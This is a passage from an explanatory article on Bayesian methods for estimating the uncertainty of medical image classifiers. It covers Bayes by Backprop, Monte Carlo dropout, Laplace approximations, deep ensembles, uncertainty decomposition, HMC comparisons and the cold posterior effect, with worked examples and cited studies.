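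This divisor grows with the disagreement about each image, whereas temperature scaling uses the same divisor for every image. An image with a logit of 4 and a variance of 25 gets a probability of 0.77, while one with a logit of 2 and no variance gets 0.88. Averaging can therefore change the order in which a network ranks patients, which temperature scaling cannot do with two classes. The new order can change the AUC and the choice of images to defer.

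Averaging the networks' predictions gives less confidence than the average logit would, but it can give more than some of the individual networks. In the three-weight example, the full average is 0.81. The mean weight, 3.4, would give 0.84, and the most probable weight, 2, would give only 0.73. Training with weight decay amounts to choosing the single most probable set of weights under a Gaussian prior, as Blundell, Cornebise and colleagues (2015) explain in *Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks*. A Bayesian average can therefore be more confident than an ordinary network trained with weight decay when the posterior is lopsided.

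### Learning a mean and a spread for every filter weight

Variational inference replaces the posterior with a simpler distribution, $q$, and adjusts $q$ to match the posterior as closely as its form allows. Blundell and colleagues' version, Bayes by Backprop, needs little more than ordinary training methods. Shridhar, Laumann and Liwicki (2019) applied it to convolution filters in *A Comprehensive guide to Bayesian Convolutional Neural Network with Variational Inference*.

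Each filter weight receives its own Gaussian distribution, with a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation, or spread, $\sigma$. A filter of three by three weights on a greyscale image then has eighteen numbers to learn instead of nine. The spread must stay positive, so training adjusts an unrestricted number $\rho$ and computes $\sigma = \log(1 + e^{\rho})$. One training step runs as follows:

1. Draw a random number $\varepsilon$ for each weight from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1.
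2. Compute each weight as $w = \mu + \sigma\varepsilon$. With $\mu = 0.8$, $\rho = -1$ and $\varepsilon = -0.5$, the spread is 0.31 and the weight is 0.64.
3. Slide the sampled filter across the training images as in any convolutional network, and continue through the layers to the softmax.
4. Calculate a loss called the variational free energy.
5. Change $\mu$ and $\rho$ a little in the direction that lowers it.

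The free energy comes from the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one distribution lies from another, which is zero only when they are identical. Inserting Bayes' rule into the divergence between $q$ and the posterior gives

$$\mathrm{KL}\bigl[q(w)\,\|\,P(w \mid D)\bigr] = \underbrace{\mathrm{KL}\bigl[q(w)\,\|\,P(w)\bigr]}_{\text{prior term}} \;\underbrace{-\;\mathbb{E}_{q}\bigl[\log P(D \mid w)\bigr]}_{\text{data term}} \;+\; \log P(D)$$

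The free energy is the sum of the first two terms. The last term contains the sum that nobody can calculate, but it doesn't depend on $\mu$ or $\sigma$. Minimising the free energy therefore also minimises the distance to the posterior.

The data term is the familiar cross-entropy, added up over the training images and averaged over random draws of the weights. The prior term is a penalty for moving away from the prior. If the prior is a Gaussian with mean 0 and spread $s$, each weight's penalty is

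$$\log\frac{s}{\sigma} + \frac{\sigma^2 + \mu^2}{2s^2} - \frac{1}{2}$$

The $\mu^2$ term acts as weight decay on the means, as *Bayesian Recurrent Neural Networks* (2017) notes. The logarithm penalises narrow distributions. With $s = 1$ and $\mu = 0.8$, the total penalty is 1.03 for a spread of 0.31 and 3.33 for a spread of 0.03. Training narrows a weight's distribution that far only if this improves the data term by more than 2.3.

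How much a weight's distribution narrows during training depends on the images. Random changes to a weight that matters for many diagnoses raise the cross-entropy, so training shrinks its spread. A weight that hardly affects any training image keeps a spread close to the prior's. The spreads also narrow as data accumulate, because the data term in the loss grows with the number of images while the prior term does not. The remaining spread represents epistemic uncertainty.

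The update uses the slope $g$ of the loss with respect to the sampled weight, which backpropagation, the usual algorithm for calculating slopes, already supplies. Because $w = \mu + \sigma\varepsilon$, the data term's slope is $g$ for the mean and $g\varepsilon$ for the spread. Over many draws the positive and negative values of $g\varepsilon$ cancel if the loss is a straight line near $\mu$. If the loss curves upwards, a net push towards a smaller spread remains. That push balances the prior term when

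$$\frac{1}{\sigma^2} = \text{average curvature of the data term} + \frac{1}{s^2}$$

so the spread of a weight reflects how sharply the fit to the training images worsens when only that weight moves.

Shridhar and colleagues save computation by sampling a filter's outputs instead of its weights. One convolution, of the inputs with the weight means, gives the mean output at each position. A second, of the squared inputs with the squared standard deviations, gives the output variance. For example, if a filter has two weights with means 0.5 and 0.25 and standard deviations 0.1 and 0.2, and it is applied to brightness values of 1 and 2, the output has mean 1.0 and variance $1 \times 0.01 + 4 \times 0.04 = 0.17$. The layer then adds random noise with that variance to the mean.

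After training, the network draws a fresh set of weights for each pass over the new image and averages the softmax outputs to make its prediction. There is no more reason to expect good calibration from a single pass than from a deterministic network, because the uncertainty estimate comes from comparing passes. The Bayesian network needs twice as many parameters as a deterministic one, and a separate pass for each draw the developer wants. Shridhar and colleagues halved the number of filters to keep their network the same size as a deterministic one.

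### Dropout at test time

Dropout, a common defence against overfitting, randomly switches off units for each training image. To classify new images, the network normally uses all its units and scales down the weights to compensate. Gal and Ghahramani (2015) showed in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* that this training procedure performs a kind of variational inference. Switching a unit off sets its outgoing weights to zero, so random switching defines a distribution over sets of weights. The usual loss, cross-entropy plus weight decay, approximates the free energy of that distribution.

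Monte Carlo dropout therefore keeps switching units off at random at test time. The network classifies the same image many times, each time with a different selection of units, and averages the softmax outputs. The method adds no parameters and works with any network trained with dropout.

Around 2015, convolutional networks mostly used dropout only in the last layers, which treats only those weights as uncertain. Gal and Ghahramani's *Bayesian Convolutional Neural Networks with Bernoulli Approximate Variational Inference* (2015) also placed dropout after every convolution, so that each filter drops out at random positions in the image. The usual shortcut of scaling down the weights at test time worked poorly in such a network. Averaging 50 random passes worked better, and in the small network LeNet it improved accuracy on handwritten digits and the CIFAR-10 photographs.

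In *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, Gal and Ghahramani fitted networks to about 200 measurements of carbon dioxide in the air over Hawaii, then used them to predict a value far beyond the last measurement. With ordinary dropout, the prediction was senseless and came with no warning. With Monte Carlo dropout, the prediction was still senseless, but the results varied widely between passes, which marked it as unreliable.

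Zou and colleagues say that most earlier studies of uncertainty in medical image classification relied on Monte Carlo dropout. They criticise the method because its results are random and it needs many forward passes.

### The Laplace approximation

The Laplace approximation is applied after ordinary training. It places a Gaussian distribution over the weights, centred on their trained values, and sets its width from the curvature of the loss at that point. The Gaussian is narrow if the loss rises steeply when a weight moves, because the training images then determine the weight closely, and wide if the loss is flat. With more than one weight, a covariance matrix describes the width, giving the variance of each weight and the covariance between each pair. This matrix is the inverse of the matrix of second derivatives of the total loss, including the weight penalty.

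In the one-weight classifier, a Gaussian prior with a spread of 4 corresponds to a weight decay of $\lambda = 0.031$. Training gives a weight of 2.48, where the curvature is 0.205, so the weight has a variance of $1/0.205 = 4.9$ and a spread of 2.2. For the ambiguous lump at $x = 0.5$, the logit has a mean of 1.24 and a variance of 1.2. Averaging over the weight distribution gives a cancer probability of 0.73, compared with 0.78 using the trained weight alone.

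The full covariance matrix is too large for a modern network. ResNet-50 has about 25 million weights, so the matrix would have some 600 trillion entries. Developers can ignore correlations between weights, which gives the diagonal version, or simplify them layer by layer, which gives the Kronecker-factored version. They can also treat every layer except the last as fixed. With 2,048 features and a single logit, the matrix then has about 4 million entries. The last-layer version does not capture uncertainty about the features, such as whether the network has learned to recognise the right texture.

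The averaging formula divides the logit by a positive number, so it never changes which of two diagnoses is more probable. A hospital could therefore add a last-layer Laplace approximation to an existing two-class network without losing accuracy at the 0.5 threshold, whereas Monte Carlo dropout could lower that accuracy.

### Deep ensembles and the dispute over their name

A deep ensemble is a set of networks trained separately from different random starting weights. Its prediction is the average of their softmax outputs, and the disagreement between the networks serves as a measure of epistemic uncertainty. Because each network needs its own full training run, an ensemble usually has only five to ten members, according to Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022) in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*.

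The methods add computing time at different stages. The times in this table come from *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2020) and are for an 18-layer ResNet on the CIFAR-10 photographs. A deterministic network took 1.2 seconds to classify the same test images.

| Method | Training | Stored numbers | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
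| Bayes by Backprop | One run, slower to converge | Two per weight | One pass per draw |
| Monte Carlo dropout | One ordinary run | One per weight | One pass per draw, often dozens |
| Laplace, all layers | One ordinary run plus 23 seconds (diagonal) or 78 seconds (Kronecker-factored) | Weights and a simplified covariance | 100 or 151 seconds with 20 draws |
| Laplace, last layer | One ordinary run plus 23 seconds | Weights and the last layer's covariance | 1.7 seconds |
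| Deep ensemble | Five to ten runs | Five to ten sets of weights | Five to ten passes |

A computer with enough capacity can run the passes side by side, which shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the computation.

Researchers disagree about whether deep ensembles are Bayesian. Gheiji and colleagues call them non-Bayesian, and Zou and colleagues list them as a separate family. Wimmer and colleagues treat ensemble members as samples from a distribution over predictions, like posterior draws in a Bayesian network, but consider so few samples a coarse approximation. Deep ensembles and Bayesian networks use the same averaging step. Blundell and colleagues describe exact Bayesian prediction as an ensemble of infinitely many networks, each weighted by the posterior.

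Nothing in the training procedure ensures that it reaches different sets of weights in proportion to their posterior probability, and the one-weight classifier is a counterexample. If three copies start at weights of −1, 0 and 1 and train without a penalty for 58 units of time, they end at 3.98, 4.01 and 4.05. All three give the lump at 0.5 a 0.88 probability of cancer. Two training images cannot justify such close agreement, and the Laplace approximation gave a spread of 2.2 for the same weight. In a deep network, different starting weights lead to different features, so the members' predictions differ much more, but the size of the difference still depends on the training procedure.

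Wang, Faza and colleagues (2026) make a similar objection in *Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization*. They argue that disagreement between ensemble members mainly reflects the random starting weights, whereas more important uncertainty comes from differences between the training data and the patients the model is used on. This criticism concerns the uncertainty estimate and would apply whether or not ensembles count as Bayesian. The label is unsettled even for Monte Carlo dropout, which Zou and colleagues' review lists under Bayesian methods for classification but under non-Bayesian methods for segmentation, the task of outlining structures in an image.

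### A ceiling on confidence far from the training images

As the previous section described, Hein and colleagues proved that a ReLU network's confidence approaches 1 as an image's pixel values grow without limit. Kristiadi and colleagues proved that a Gaussian distribution over the weights can prevent this. In the one-weight classifier, multiplying $x$ by ten multiplies both the mean and the spread of the logit by ten. Once both are large, the confidence depends only on their ratio. With the Laplace values above, a mean of 2.48 and a spread of 2.2, the probability of cancer rises from 0.73 at $x = 0.5$ to 0.86 at $x = 10$ and stays there as $x$ grows. The single trained weight would give a probability indistinguishable from 1 at $x = 10$.

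For a network with a Gaussian distribution over its last layer only, the theorem states that

$$\lim_{\delta \to \infty} \text{confidence}(\delta x) \;\le\; \mathrm{logistic}\!\left(\frac{\|\boldsymbol{\mu}\|}{\sqrt{(\pi/8)\,\lambda_{\min}}}\right)$$

where $\delta$ is the number that multiplies the image $x$, $\|\boldsymbol{\mu}\|$ is the length of the mean weight vector, and $\lambda_{\min}$ is the variance of the weights in the direction in which they vary least. The proof follows the one-weight case. If the features that reach the last layer have length $r$, the mean logit is at most $\|\boldsymbol{\mu}\|\,r$, while its variance is at least $\lambda_{\min}r^2$. The length $r$ then cancels from the fraction. A second theorem gives a similar ceiling for a Gaussian over all the weights.

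The ceiling on confidence may be too high to be useful. With a mean vector of length 10 and a spread of 0.5 in the least uncertain direction, the ceiling differs from 1 only in the fourteenth decimal place. More training images usually narrow the posterior, which raises the ceiling. The theorems also cover only two-class networks and rely on the approximate formula for the average probability. Like Hein's theorem, they concern inputs scaled up without limit, not scans from an unfamiliar machine. They hold for any Gaussian over the weights, even one unrelated to the posterior, so they do not show that the resulting confidence is correct.

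Kristiadi and colleagues tested the last-layer Laplace approximation on random noise images with pixel values multiplied by 100. For a network that distinguished two easily confused classes of CIFAR-10 photographs, mean confidence on the noise was 98.9% without any correction, 97.6% after temperature scaling and 50.6% with the Laplace approximation. The Laplace approximation also lowered mean confidence on ordinary test photographs from 96.3% to 76.4%. Whether that drop improved or worsened calibration depends on the network's accuracy on those photographs.

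The noise test favours the method because the researchers had chosen the width of the prior partly to give low confidence on noise images. With ten classes and stronger scaling, the last-layer approximation reduced confidence on noise from 98.7% to 17.4% in the CIFAR-10 network but left it at 99.9% in the handwritten-digit network. The Kronecker-factored version for all layers reduced it to 55.6% there.

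A more realistic test used photographs of house numbers as input to the CIFAR-10 network. The last-layer approximation lowered the network's mean confidence on them from 62.5% to 45.9%. But it also lowered confidence on familiar photographs, and the AUC for telling the two kinds of image apart by confidence rose only from 95.8% to 96.4%. A hospital that used confidence to pick out unfamiliar images would have gained little from the approximation.

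### Splitting predictive uncertainty into two parts

Every method so far produces several predictions for the same image. Let $p_1, \dots, p_T$ be the probabilities of cancer from $T$ passes, or from the $T$ members of an ensemble, and let $\bar p$ be their average. If the diagnosis counts as 1 for cancer and 0 for benign, its variance under the average prediction is $\bar p(1 - \bar p)$. Adding and subtracting the average of $p_t^2$ splits this variance:

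$$\bar p(1-\bar p) = \underbrace{\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} p_t(1-p_t)}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} (p_t-\bar p)^2}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

The aleatoric part is the variance that would remain on average if one of the $T$ networks were correct. The epistemic part is the variance between the networks, and it vanishes when they agree. Won, Paik and colleagues (2019), in *Uncertainty quantification using Bayesian neural networks in classification*, developed this kind of split for images of stroke lesions and retinal blood vessels. With several diagnoses, each $p_t$ becomes a list of probabilities, $\mathbf{p}_t$, and the two parts become matrices:

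$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\bigl[\mathrm{diag}(\mathbf{p}_t) - \mathbf{p}_t\mathbf{p}_t^{\top}\bigr] \;+\; \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(\mathbf{p}_t-\bar{\mathbf{p}})(\mathbf{p}_t-\bar{\mathbf{p}})^{\top}$$

The diagonal entries give the two variances for each diagnosis. Thiagarajan and colleagues use this form for their breast tissue images.

Consider two mammograms, each with four passes:

| | Mammogram A | Mammogram B |
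|---|---|---|
| Probability of cancer in each pass | 0.95, 0.90, 0.60, 0.55 | 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75 |
| Average | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Aleatoric variance | 0.156 | 0.188 |
| Epistemic variance | 0.031 | 0 |
| Total variance | 0.188 | 0.188 |

A deferral rule based on confidence would treat the two images alike. A rule based on epistemic variance would defer A first, because the plausible networks give different predictions for it, and more training images like it might reduce those differences. For B, the networks all predict that about three in four such lumps are malignant, so the sensible next step is another kind of test, perhaps a biopsy.

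A second version of the split measures uncertainty by entropy, which is largest when all diagnoses are equally probable and zero when one is certain. For two diagnoses, $H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$, in units called bits. The total is the entropy of the average prediction, the aleatoric part is the average entropy of the individual predictions, and the difference between them is the epistemic part:

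$$\underbrace{H(\bar p)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} H(p_t)}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{I}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

$I$ is the mutual information between the diagnosis and the choice of network, or how much learning which network is right would reduce the doubt about the diagnosis, on average. For mammogram A, the total uncertainty is 0.81 bits, of which 0.68 is aleatoric and 0.13 epistemic. For B, all 0.81 bits are aleatoric. According to *Ensemble-based Uncertainty Quantification* (2021), fixing one network removes all doubt about which network is right, so the remaining entropy must be aleatoric. Because the right network is unknown, the formula averages this entropy over the possible networks.

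The epistemic part is unreliable when it is estimated from only a few passes. The variance formula divides by $T$, so with independent draws it underestimates the variance between networks by a fraction $1/T$ on average, or 20% for an ensemble of five. Wimmer and colleagues add that a small ensemble will systematically miss unlikely but possible predictions, which affects the epistemic part most.

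### Objections to the split, and replies

Wimmer and colleagues accept that the entropy formula is correct as mathematics. They dispute that its two parts deserve the names aleatoric and epistemic. One of their objections is that mutual information is not largest when a model is most ignorant. The variance split shares this fault, as these four possible beliefs about a patient's probability of cancer show:

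| Belief | Mutual information (bits) | Epistemic variance |
|---|---|---|
| Every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely | 0.28 | 0.083 |
| Either 0 or 1, with equal chance | 1.00 | 0.250 |
| Either 0.50 or 0.60, with equal chance | 0.007 | 0.0025 |
| Either 0.89 or 0.99, with equal chance | 0.037 | 0.0025 |

The first belief represents complete ignorance, yet its epistemic part is far smaller than that of the second, which allows only two predictions, each made with certainty. Wimmer and colleagues conclude that mutual information measures conflict between predictions more than lack of knowledge. That may be good enough for deciding which images a doctor should see, since a direct contradiction between plausible networks is a strong reason to refer a patient.

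They also object that mutual information changes when a belief shifts along the probability scale without becoming wider, while the variance does not. In the last two rows the gap is 0.10, but mutual information is five times larger near the top of the scale. Whether this sensitivity is a defect depends on the decision. Probabilities of 0.89 and 0.99 for "benign" mean cancer risks of 11% and 1%, which lie on opposite sides of the 2% threshold for a biopsy after a mammogram. Risks of 50% and 40% would both lead to a biopsy.

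The most damaging objection is that the estimate of aleatoric uncertainty, meaning ambiguity in the image, also depends on how uncertain the model is about its weights, because the formula averages the entropy over networks that may all be wrong. Before training, a two-class model with a uniform distribution over the class probability gives 0.72 bits of aleatoric uncertainty, while the true ambiguity could be anything from zero to one bit. Adding the aleatoric and epistemic parts makes sense if they measure separate things, but here the size of one depends on the other.

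Wimmer and colleagues looked for this effect with ensembles of ten networks and with Laplace approximations, on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 photographs. As they increased the training set from 1% to 100% of the available images, the aleatoric estimate started high and fell in three of the four combinations of method and dataset, even though the true ambiguity of the test images stayed the same. A radiology department with few training images would therefore see inflated aleatoric uncertainty and might wrongly conclude that more images would not help.

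Two further experiments tested whether the aleatoric and epistemic parts respond to the right causes. When the researchers shrank the photographs and digits to about three by three pixels, the aleatoric part generally rose as expected, but the epistemic part mostly stayed close to zero even where accuracy fell sharply. They also trained networks to tell tall rectangles from wide ones, then gave them random polygons that belonged to neither class. With the Laplace approximation, almost all the added uncertainty was epistemic, while with the ensemble it was split between the two parts.

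In these experiments, total uncertainty behaved "fairly sensibly", in Wimmer and colleagues' words. Most of the criticism therefore doesn't apply to a rule that defers images based on total uncertainty, or simply on the confidence of the averaged prediction. The objections matter most for uses that depend on the split between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty, such as deciding whether to collect more training images or order another test for the patient.

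Other researchers still aim to separate the parts but use different measures. *Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) proposes measuring uncertainty separately for each class, which would show how much of a skin network's uncertainty concerns melanoma. Wang and colleagues replace the ensemble's average probability for each diagnosis with a range from its members' lowest probability to their highest. Mammogram A would receive a range of 0.55 to 0.95 for cancer, and mammogram B the single value 0.75.

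They also change what makes the networks disagree. In an ensemble of five, the networks learn from the 50%, 62.5%, 75%, 87.5% and 100% of each training batch on which their own loss is highest. The difficult images may represent patient groups that are rare in the training data, so the disagreement should partly reflect what would happen if those groups became common. Wang and colleagues report that these ensembles are better than standard ones at detecting unfamiliar images and selecting predictions to defer, including on medical images. That supports using the range as a practical warning signal, but not as a measure of how much is unknown. Wimmer and colleagues see promise in moving beyond ordinary probability distributions, but caution that this does not necessarily make it simpler to separate the two kinds of uncertainty.

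## How far practical Bayesian networks fall short of the exact calculation

If the prior and the likelihood describe how the data arose, averaging predictions over the exact posterior does at least as well on average as any other method of prediction. Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020) use this standard result in one of their tests in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*. A diagnostic network may have an unsuitable prior or likelihood, and it always approximates the exact posterior. Researchers have studied each of these faults, mostly on artificial data and small photographs, because a near-exact calculation takes too much computation for anything larger.

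### Doubt between groups of training images

Suppose a hospital's training X-rays come from two machines, one with low exposure and one with high, and a new machine's exposure falls in between. Many networks could fit both groups and still disagree about the new images, so a Bayesian network should be less certain about them. Foong, Burt and colleagues (2019), in *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks*, proved that two common methods, Monte Carlo dropout and mean-field variational inference, cannot express this added uncertainty in a ReLU network with one hidden layer. Mean-field variational inference gives every weight its own independent Gaussian, as Bayes by Backprop does.

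A network with one input $x$ and three hidden units shows why. Its output is

$$f(x) = w_1\max(0, x+1) + w_2\max(0, x) + w_3\max(0, x-1)$$

and the two training groups lie at $x=-1$ and $x=1$. If the weights are $u$, $-2u$ and $u$, the output is zero at both groups for any value of $u$, but it equals $u$ at the midpoint. A posterior that leaves $u$ undetermined is therefore certain about both groups and uncertain between them. This only works if the three weights vary together. If they vary independently with variances $v_1$, $v_2$ and $v_3$, the output has variance $v_1$ at the midpoint and $4v_1 + v_2$ at $x=1$. The midpoint can never have more than a quarter of the variance at $x=1$, so training that makes the network sure about the right-hand group makes it sure about the middle as well.

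Foong and colleagues proved that, under mean-field inference, the variance at a point cannot exceed the sum of the variances at two points on either side of it. This holds on certain lines through input space, including those through the origin. With dropout, the variance cannot exceed the larger of the two on any line, provided that dropout is not applied to the inputs.

A second hidden layer removes the limit in principle, because both methods can then represent any continuous pattern of means and variances. In practice, training did not produce the right pattern. Foong and colleagues compared both methods with exact inference in an infinitely wide network, using artificial data with two clusters. Between the clusters, the approximate standard deviations were often about ten times too small, and extra layers did not help. Even when training started from a distribution with the right uncertainty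 there, minimising the free energy removed it.

They also tested whether the uncertainty was useful for choosing data. Each model started with five labelled examples from a dataset on ship engines and then requested labels for 50 more, always the one it was most uncertain about. The table gives the prediction error afterwards, on a scale where always guessing the average scores about 1:

| Method | One hidden layer, uncertain examples | One hidden layer, random examples | Four hidden layers, uncertain examples | Four hidden layers, random examples |
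|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact inference, infinite width | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.16 |
| Mean-field | 0.94 | 0.15 | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.69 | 0.22 | 0.45 | 0.47 |

Choices based on the approximate uncertainty were far worse than random ones with one hidden layer, and no better than random with four. These examples have 14 inputs, whereas a scan has many thousands of pixels and rarely lies directly between two others. Foong and colleagues consider the problem most relevant to data with few inputs.

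### Dropout and the amount of data

Epistemic uncertainty should shrink as data accumulate, but the uncertainty from dropout need not. Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018), in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, proved that copying every training example any number of times leaves the dropout distribution unchanged. Copying does not change the average loss per example, which training minimises, so the best weights and the spread between passes stay the same.

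Copying the training data does change the exact posterior. In the three-weight mammogram classifier from the previous section, copying both training images ten times lowers the posterior probability of the smallest weight from 0.54 to 0.13, because that weight fits each image slightly less well than the other two do. Osband and colleagues call their lemma "somewhat contrived", since no hospital collects identical scans, but it does show that the data do not determine the dropout rate, which is a real problem. Foong and colleagues add that the lemma keeps the weight penalty fixed, whereas the Bayesian interpretation of dropout requires the penalty to shrink as the dataset grows.

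Gal, Hron and Kendall (2017) had already accepted that the dropout rate must fall as data grow, and in *Concrete Dropout* they had the network learn it. Their loss includes a term that favours rates near 0.5, divided by the number of training examples. This term keeps the rates high when there is little data, and fitting the examples pushes them down as data grow. In a test on noisy points along a straight line, the learned rates fell from nearly 0.5 with 10 points to between 0.2 and 0.4 with 10,000, and the epistemic uncertainty fell too. Osband and colleagues reply that learning the rate improves the approximation in the limit of unlimited data, but does not guarantee how fast it improves or how close it comes to the exact answer.

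The choice of dropout rate matters. In *Practical Deep Learning with Bayesian Principles* (2019), a rate of 0.1 worked best on the CIFAR-10 photographs but badly for an 18-layer ResNet on ImageNet, a much larger collection, where the researchers used 0.05. *Rate-In* (2024) proposes adjusting the rates during prediction, and on artificial data this gave narrower and more stable uncertainty intervals than a fixed rate of 0.1. If a hospital copies the dropout rate of a published network, the resulting uncertainty estimates may not suit its own data.

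### Sampling the posterior of a full network

*What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues, 2021) measured how far the faster approximate methods are from the exact calculation in a realistic network. It used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), which treats the current weights as the position of a particle sliding over a surface shaped by the posterior. After a long slide, the particle's position becomes the next candidate sample, and an accept-or-reject step corrects for numerical error. If the process runs long enough, the samples follow the posterior.

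Izmailov and colleagues ran three separate chains for a 20-layer ResNet on 40,960 CIFAR-10 photographs. Each sample took 70,248 calculations of the loss gradient over the whole training set. They discarded the first 50 samples of each chain and kept the next 240. In total, this equalled more than 60 million epochs of ordinary training, while Wenzel and colleagues trained their ordinary ResNet-20 for 200 epochs. The three chains agreed closely on about 91% of the predicted probabilities, although some individual weights differed. This agreement makes the samples a good reference, but no test can prove that a chain has found every important region of the posterior.

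The comparison included stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which adds random noise to ordinary training steps and keeps snapshots of the weights. The "distance" column gives half the summed differences between a method's class probabilities and those of HMC, averaged over the test photographs:

| Method | Accuracy | Same top class as HMC | Distance from HMC | Accuracy on corrupted photographs |
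|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 89.6% | 94.0% (one chain against the other two) | 0.074 (one chain against the other two) | 70.9% |
| One ordinary network | 83.4% | 85.5% | 0.190 | 71.0% |
| Mean-field | 86.5% | 88.8% | 0.136 | 75.4% |
| Deep ensemble of 50 | 88.5% | 91.5% | 0.115 | 77.0% |
| SGLD | 89.3% | 91.5% | 0.110 | 78.8% |

On ordinary photographs, near-exact Bayesian averaging was six percentage points more accurate than a single network. Deep ensembles came closer to the near-exact result than mean-field inference, an established Bayesian method, even though some researchers don't consider ensembles Bayesian. The comparison did not include Monte Carlo dropout or the Laplace approximation.

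A method's closeness to the posterior did not predict its calibration. The single network was very overconfident, and all the other methods, including HMC, were somewhat underconfident. Deep ensembles and mean-field inference were the best calibrated, even though mean-field inference was the furthest from HMC of all the averaging methods. A Bayesian network may therefore be well calibrated because of the errors in its approximation.

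Izmailov and colleagues also trained without data augmentation (flipping, shifting or otherwise altering training images) because it does not fit the likelihood. The ordinary ResNet-20 that Wenzel and colleagues trained with augmentation reached 92.2% accuracy, more than HMC did without it. The two set-ups differ in other ways too, but a developer who had to give up augmentation for an exact posterior could lose more accuracy than averaging over the posterior gains.

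### Why exact averaging fails on corrupted images

The last column of the table gives results on test photographs corrupted in 16 ways, such as with noise, blur or fog, at five levels of severity. HMC lost its whole advantage on these photographs. It classified 44% of the most severely pixelated ones correctly, against 69% for an ordinary network trained with weight decay. In *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021) trace the failure to weights that the training images never constrain.

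If every training image has black corners, a network that gives each pixel its own weights always multiplies the corner pixels' weights by zero. Those weights do not affect any training prediction, so their posterior is the same as their prior. Ordinary training with weight decay shrinks them to zero. If a later image has grey corners, the grey does not affect the ordinary network's output, but the Bayesian network multiplies it by weights drawn from the prior and passes the result to the next layer.

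A convolutional filter slides over the whole image, so none of its weights belong to a corner. It has the same weakness when pixels within a small patch always vary together. Take a filter with two weights that covers two neighbouring pixels, and suppose that in training the two pixels are always equal. Only the sum $w_1 + w_2$ affects the predictions, and the difference keeps its prior distribution. If noise changes the pixel values from 1 and 1 to 1.2 and 0.8, the filter's output becomes

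$$1.2\,w_1 + 0.8\,w_2 = (w_1 + w_2) + 0.2\,(w_1 - w_2)$$

With a prior spread of 1 for each weight, the last term is random with a standard deviation of 0.28. Weight decay makes the two weights equal, so the term is zero. In a linear model these random errors would cancel in the average, but a ReLU removes the negative ones, so the positive ones remain.

This account explains why noise did the most damage, since noise breaks the regularities between neighbouring pixels, which rotating or shifting an image mostly preserves. On handwritten digits with added fog or brightness, a Bayesian CNN with one choice of prior did no better than guessing, while a deep ensemble kept more than 90% accuracy. Under severe pixelation and one type of noise, the Bayesian network also had worse log-likelihood and ECE than the single ordinary network, although it was better on average over all the corruptions.

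Deep ensembles avoid the problem because each member is an ordinary network, and training pulls its weights towards zero in the unconstrained directions. Dropout also stays close to ordinary training. Izmailov and colleagues designed a prior that allows the weights little variation in directions where the training images hardly vary. With this prior, the Bayesian network was competitive with deep ensembles on CIFAR-10, although it still did worse than an ordinary network when the contrast changed. None of these tests used medical scans, but a new scanner changes the texture of the noise, which is similar to the corruption that hurt exact averaging most.

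### Sharpening the posterior

The remaining doubts concern the prior and the likelihood. Wenzel and colleagues raised them by changing the posterior's temperature $T$:

$$P_T(w \mid D) \propto \bigl[P(D \mid w)\,P(w)\bigr]^{1/T}$$

At $T = 1$ this is the ordinary posterior. A temperature of 0.1 makes it sharper, as if every training image had appeared ten times, and a temperature near zero leaves only the most probable weights. Temperature scaling, by contrast, does not change the distribution of the weights.

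If the prior and likelihood were right, no other temperature would beat $T=1$ on average. Wenzel and colleagues found that a Bayesian ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 predicted worse at $T=1$ than a single ordinary network. Accuracy and cross-entropy improved markedly below $T=0.1$ and were still better at $T=0.0001$. The Brier score and ECE also improved. They called this the cold posterior effect. They also found that developers of variational networks had often done something similar, multiplying the prior term of the free energy by a factor between 0.5 and 0.00001.

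They then looked for the cause. Poor sampling seemed unlikely, because although their sampler needed less computation than HMC, the two agreed on artificial data drawn from the model itself, and $T=1$ was best there. The usual Gaussian prior seemed a more likely cause. Each random draw of weights from it gave a network that put almost all photographs into the same few classes. Changing the width of the prior did not remove the effect.

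Izmailov and colleagues attribute the cold posterior effect to data augmentation. When they switched augmentation off in Wenzel and colleagues' code, the effect disappeared. Augmentation shows the network several versions of each photograph, but the likelihood counts the photograph only once. If the versions together provide as much evidence as five photographs, a temperature of 1/5 corrects the count. However, Wenzel and colleagues also saw the effect in a text classifier trained without augmentation. Izmailov and colleagues found $T=1$ best in their HMC runs on the same classifier. They used a prior variance of 1/40, whereas Wenzel and colleagues had used 1, so the prior may explain the disagreement.

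Laurence Aitchison proposed label curation as another cause. Suppose an image enters a dataset only if three readers independently agree on its diagnosis. If a network gives each reader a probability $p$ of choosing that diagnosis, the likelihood for the image should be $p^3$, but the standard likelihood is $p$. Cubing the likelihood sharpens it. According to *Cold Posteriors through PAC-Bayes* (2022), curation explains only part of the effect. *Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior* (2021) reproduced the effect with each of those three factors alone, which suggests that it has no single cause.

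Zhang, Wu and colleagues, in a chapter of *On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2024), prove that, for all these causes, a wrong prior or likelihood leads to the effect only if the resulting posterior underfits, meaning it fits the data too loosely. They conclude that adjusting the temperature is a legitimate remedy. Another option is empirical Bayes, which chooses the prior's width by maximising the probability of the training data. Clarté and colleagues found it well calibrated in their simplified two-layer network, although it made more classification errors than a network with optimally tuned regularisation.

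### A hospital with a few thousand scans

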